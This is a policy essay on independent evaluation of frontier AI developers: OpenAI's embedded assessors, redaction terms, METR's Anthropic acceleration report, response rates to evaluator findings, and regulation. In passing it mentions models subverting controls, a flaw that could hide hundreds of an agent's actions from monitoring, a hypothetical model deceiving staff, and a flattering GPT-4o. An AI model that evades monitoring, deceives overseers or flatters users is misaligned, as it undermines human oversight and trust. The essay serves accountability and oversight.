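In October, OpenAI dismissed three employees. A spokesperson told CNBC that they had violated its policies on "accessing and handling sensitive company information". Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with third-party evaluators. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. OpenAI disputed this characterisation and said it was committed to embedding outside assessors. The public statements don't settle why the employees were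 dismissed, and the two explanations could both be true, since an employee who tells an evaluator too much may also break a rule on confidential information. Whatever the reason, employees who think they could lose their jobs for talking to evaluators will tell them less.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November and named Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI said the assessments also supported its commitments under the White House accord. California sued OpenAI the same week, and the state's attorney general alleged 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control".

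In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that the programme may well satisfy the accord but falls short of Altman's pledge. He welcomes it anyway, because the partners are credible and nobody forced OpenAI to invite them. The best evidence on the pledge is the statement by Transluce, one of the partners, in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

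### What the assessors at OpenAI may see

Apollo will send six people to OpenAI for four months to look for signs that models subvert the company's controls. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, relaying a TechCrunch report, says they will receive relevant code, data and records of training runs, and will be able to question unfinished versions of models. The access covers only the claims, models and periods that the two sides have agreed on. OpenAI may withhold information for technical, security or intellectual-property reasons. It has promised not to withhold information merely because it is unfavourable, but outsiders will have trouble telling that reason from the permitted ones.

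METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run and can set its own priorities within that run. But OpenAI acknowledges that the work will be less extensive than METR proposed in October, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). METR had asked, ideally, for access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying the same questions. Mother Jones discloses that its parent organisation is suing OpenAI.

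Transluce's six-week review was due to start in early December. Its staff will examine a selection of OpenAI's alignment tests and work with a handful of models, at least one of which OpenAI uses only internally. OpenAI must approve each member of the team. Transluce can ask for more access during the review and will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

Goodfire will help monitor and debug training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz compares this to contract work and cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. The work may make the models safer, but it gives the public less of an independent check than the other three assessments could.

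Access to employees has caused the sharpest dispute. Apollo may speak only to staff whom OpenAI has authorised, though it can suggest names. If anyone else approaches its team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objected to these limits because employees "help you find your blind spots". She also pointed out that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors may ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors.

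OpenAI has a legitimate reason for some limits, because AI companies fear that an evaluator could take their secrets to a rival. But the rule about unauthorised staff also prevents employees from raising serious concerns with Apollo in confidence, and few are likely to try after the October dismissals.

In December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that researchers at Nightingale thought the limits on access could prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive finding. Reporting an inconclusive result would be disappointing, but more honest than giving a confident verdict on incomplete evidence.

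More access doesn't guarantee better evidence. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) asks how to make the results of such access useful. In the investigation of the Hugging Face attack, three researchers had six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits, and faced so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents. They warned that these agents had much worse judgement than human researchers. A small team with full access to a large company's files might face the same difficulty.

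### Who may edit the reports

An evaluator that sees a company's confidential material usually gives the company some control over what the evaluator publishes. The terms varied considerably, even within 2026. METR disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve METR's summary of the GPT-5.6 Sol tests. In a later review of OpenAI's system for monitoring agents, METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, saw internal code and documents and spoke to some technical staff. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI received all 61 pages of their findings, while the public got a broad summary.

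| Work | What the company may do to the report | What the evaluator may tell readers |
|---|---|---|
| METR's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | Review and approve it before publication | That OpenAI had this right |
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, July–August | Redact sensitive information | A broad summary, but not where OpenAI made redactions |
| METR at Anthropic, August–October | Redact any non-public information | That Anthropic made redactions, and whether the findings depend on them |
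| Apollo at OpenAI, announced in November | Request redactions of confidential evidence; decline to confirm what employees said | How redactions and refusals limit its conclusions |
| Transluce at OpenAI, from December | Request redactions of non-public information; bar results on internal-only models | Which requests for access OpenAI refused, and whether its restrictions affected the conclusions |

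The newer agreements are better for readers because they let an evaluator describe gaps in its evidence instead of hiding them. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this right essential to the arrangement.

Two restrictions could still keep important findings from the public. Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Transluce can't publish any results on internal-only models. If it found that an unreleased model had deceived OpenAI's staff, the public would not learn this from its report. The safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board would, because it receives the unredacted version. That committee oversees OpenAI but is part of the same organisation.

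### METR's report on Anthropic

The fullest report so far from this kind of access is about how fast Anthropic is improving its models. METR worked on it from 12 August to 29 October. Infobae's Spanish-language *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) says METR received data on training, computing power and unreleased models, and interviewed staff.

METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The true figure could be from 1.3 to three times as fast. METR attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, but described this estimate as very uncertain too.

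Access made some difference to the result. Anthropic had already published an acceleration of 1.7 times in the system card for Haiku 5.5. METR's figure is higher because it included models that Anthropic had not yet released. The difference is well within the range of uncertainty, but nobody outside the company could have made the newer estimate without access. METR also gave little weight to informal polls in which employees said the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster, because they had answered with little thought and because a faster employee doesn't make the whole company faster by the same amount.

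The public can check very little of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers speed up, which would increase the risks that worried METR.

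McCandlish's argument is reasonable, since a safety report shouldn't serve as instructions for faster development. It also protects Anthropic's commercial interests. To separate the two, a second evaluator or a government body could read the unredacted evidence and say publicly whether it supports METR's conclusion.

METR has also shown that it will contradict a company that gives it access. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. Among other things, METR criticised the size and wording of a staff survey. In its review of the next edition, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning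 threshold. Anthropic still gave METR access after the first review, so unfavourable findings don't always end the relationship, though one company's response is weak evidence of how others would respond.

### Whether companies act on the findings

A correct and fully published report may still change nothing. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026, attempts to measure how often companies respond. Stephen Casper and three colleagues collected 449 reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations had published between March 2023 and August 2026, and identified 1,120 separate findings in them. They classified 211 of these findings as adverse results about an identifiable model or developer that might pose a credible hazard under developers' own safety frameworks.

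For 179 findings that met their criteria for significant risk, the researchers looked for a specific and proportionate response from the company, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. The company had to have documented the response publicly and linked it to the finding. The researchers found no such response to 154 of the findings, or 86 percent. They found some effect on government policy for 40 of the 211 adverse findings, and only one case involved binding action.

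The 86 percent is the share of findings with no public response, so it includes every problem that a company fixed without saying so or without crediting the evaluator. If companies had quietly fixed half of the 154, the true share without a response would be 43 percent. Companies have reasons to keep quiet about a repair, especially one that concerns security. The study also covers only published findings, so it leaves out what companies did about reports sent only to them. When the study came out, companies had had less than four months to respond to findings from August 2026.

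Because of these limits, the figure is a poor estimate of how often companies ignore evaluators. It is better evidence that outsiders usually can't tell whether they do. Even when a company responds publicly, doubt may remain. For example, OpenAI said it had patched every vulnerability in its live safeguards that METR and Redwood reported, including one that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from monitoring, but the two evaluators had not verified the repairs.

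### What the law requires

In the European Union, a public authority can choose both the evaluator and the tests. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the parts of the AI Act that cover general-purpose models. It can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts, and it can demand access through an API or to the source code. But it may use these powers only for certain purposes, such as checking compliance when the developer's information isn't enough, or investigating a large-scale risk. The Act doesn't subject every model to an outside test, and NPR notes that it recommends third-party evaluators to large developers but doesn't require them.

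Illinois's SB 315 requires annual audits from 2028. A yearly audit is a reasonable way to check whether a company follows its safety procedures, but it will often be too slow to catch a fault in a particular product. OpenAI, for example, began withdrawing its flattering version of GPT-4o within five days of releasing it.

In September 2026, California's governor signed SB 813, which sets up a framework for independent verification organisations, and AB 1405, which creates a state register of AI auditors. Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes independent verification organisations, proposed in 2025 that governments license them and authorise them to test whether companies meet safety criteria. Fathom also helped draft a similar provision in a federal bill, the FRONTIER Act. Anthropic and OpenAI supported the California bills, and OpenAI has also backed the federal provision.

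A licence or a register can exclude unqualified auditors, but by itself it still lets the company choose its auditor. The Commission's power takes that choice away. If a developer can pick from ten licensed organisations, it has a reason to pick the most lenient, and each organisation has a reason not to be known as the strictest. The same problem arises if auditors may choose their own test methods. Andrew Freedman, who leads Fathom, told CNBC that without government oversight, evaluators that rely on large developers for income could start "rubber-stamping stuff". Licensing helps only if the state also checks the auditors' work and can withdraw a licence.

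### Objections to private evaluation

The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil-liberties group, supports careful outside assessment but warns that a badly designed system could protect companies more than the public. *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) gives the example of a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools. The law's scope appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. The group's companion article, *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026*, adds that outside assessors, like everyone else, find it hard to build a test that measures what they want it to.

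In *The Benchmark Trap*, Branford and Kraft (2026) argue that well-funded companies gain influence from benchmarks they can afford to win, citing OpenAI's funding of FrontierMath as one example. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), by researchers from many institutions, points out that financial statements, food and consumer products face stricter outside scrutiny than AI does.

The essay *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad* makes a more radical objection, that evaluators reverse the burden of proof. It argues that they let development continue until somebody proves that a system is dangerous, when companies should have to prove that it is safe. The essay quotes the UK institute's own statement that its evaluations are "not comprehensive assessments of an AI system's safety".

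The burden of proof affects how much access a company will want to give. If a developer can release its model unless an evaluator finds a serious problem, a short test with little access, such as SecureBio's four business days with Astra, benefits the developer. If the developer needed a favourable report before release, it would have a reason to offer more time and better access. It would also have a stronger reason to look for a lenient evaluator, so the choice of evaluator would matter even more.

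The companies describe a more modest purpose. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, presents third-party assessments as a way to confirm a developer's claims and add expertise, "where appropriate", to a process that internal teams run. Evaluators tend to defend their work as useful but incomplete. Conrad Stosz of Transluce told NPR that evaluation results are among the best evidence the industry has about its models' safety. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) says that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it more direct access and editorial independence than in earlier work.

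Both sides may be right, because they are answering different questions. Outside evaluators are worth having because they have found real faults. But a favourable report from an evaluator with limited access can't establish that a model is safe, and a company that advertises the report as proof of safety is misusing it.

### Comparing the remedies

Suppose a developer pays an evaluator $1 million a year, and a harsh report has a one in four chance of losing the evaluator that client. The report then has an expected cost of $250,000. If developers instead paid into a common fund that paid the evaluator regardless of its findings, that cost would disappear, but a developer could still refuse to let the evaluator see its next model. METR is already in roughly this position, since it takes no payment for its assessments but needs the companies' permission to carry them out.

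Pooled funding therefore works best together with a rule that somebody other than the developer assigns the evaluator, and with a legal right of access. Other remedies address what happens after the evaluator arrives:

| Remedy | What it would improve | What it would leave unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled or government funding | Evaluators would not lose income over a harsh report | Developers could still refuse access |
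| Assigned auditors | Developers could not choose a lenient one | Auditors might lack the skill, time or access to do the job |
| Protected contact with staff | Employees could report problems the company had not mentioned | Evaluators would still have to verify what they heard |
| Right to publish | Companies could not suppress unfavourable conclusions | Some evidence would have to stay secret |
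| Duty to respond | The public would know what the company did about a finding | The company's answer might be inadequate or untrue |

Assigned auditors would need careful supervision. The field has only a few dozen organisations worldwide, according to Freedman, and many of their staff know people at the companies. Whoever assigns them would have to weigh expertise against independence, and could make bad choices that a developer would have to accept. A right of appeal would help, as long as the developer could challenge an evaluator only for a conflict of interest or lack of skill.

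Protecting employees who talk to evaluators would cost less and could start sooner. OpenAI could let any employee talk to an embedded evaluator about safety without telling a manager, while forbidding the evaluator to take documents or pass on trade secrets. It could also promise in writing not to punish staff for these conversations. This would address part of the concern that followed the dismissals, whatever the truth about them.

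Better technology might reduce the conflict between access and secrecy. *Position* (2025) argues that evaluating companies' private systems effectively requires privacy on both sides. The developer needs to protect its model, and the evaluator needs to keep its questions out of the developer's records. A computer that neither party fully controls could run the test and release only the results. This method would suit a fixed set of questions much better than an investigation in which evaluators read code, follow up clues and talk to staff.

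Casper and his colleagues recommend formal procedures for access, response, repair, verification and follow-up, like those for food, drugs and transport. Requiring companies to respond would be the simplest of these to introduce. A company might have 30 days, or longer for security faults, to state whether it accepts a serious finding and what it has changed. The original evaluator could then test the repair, which METR and Redwood had not done when they published their summary.
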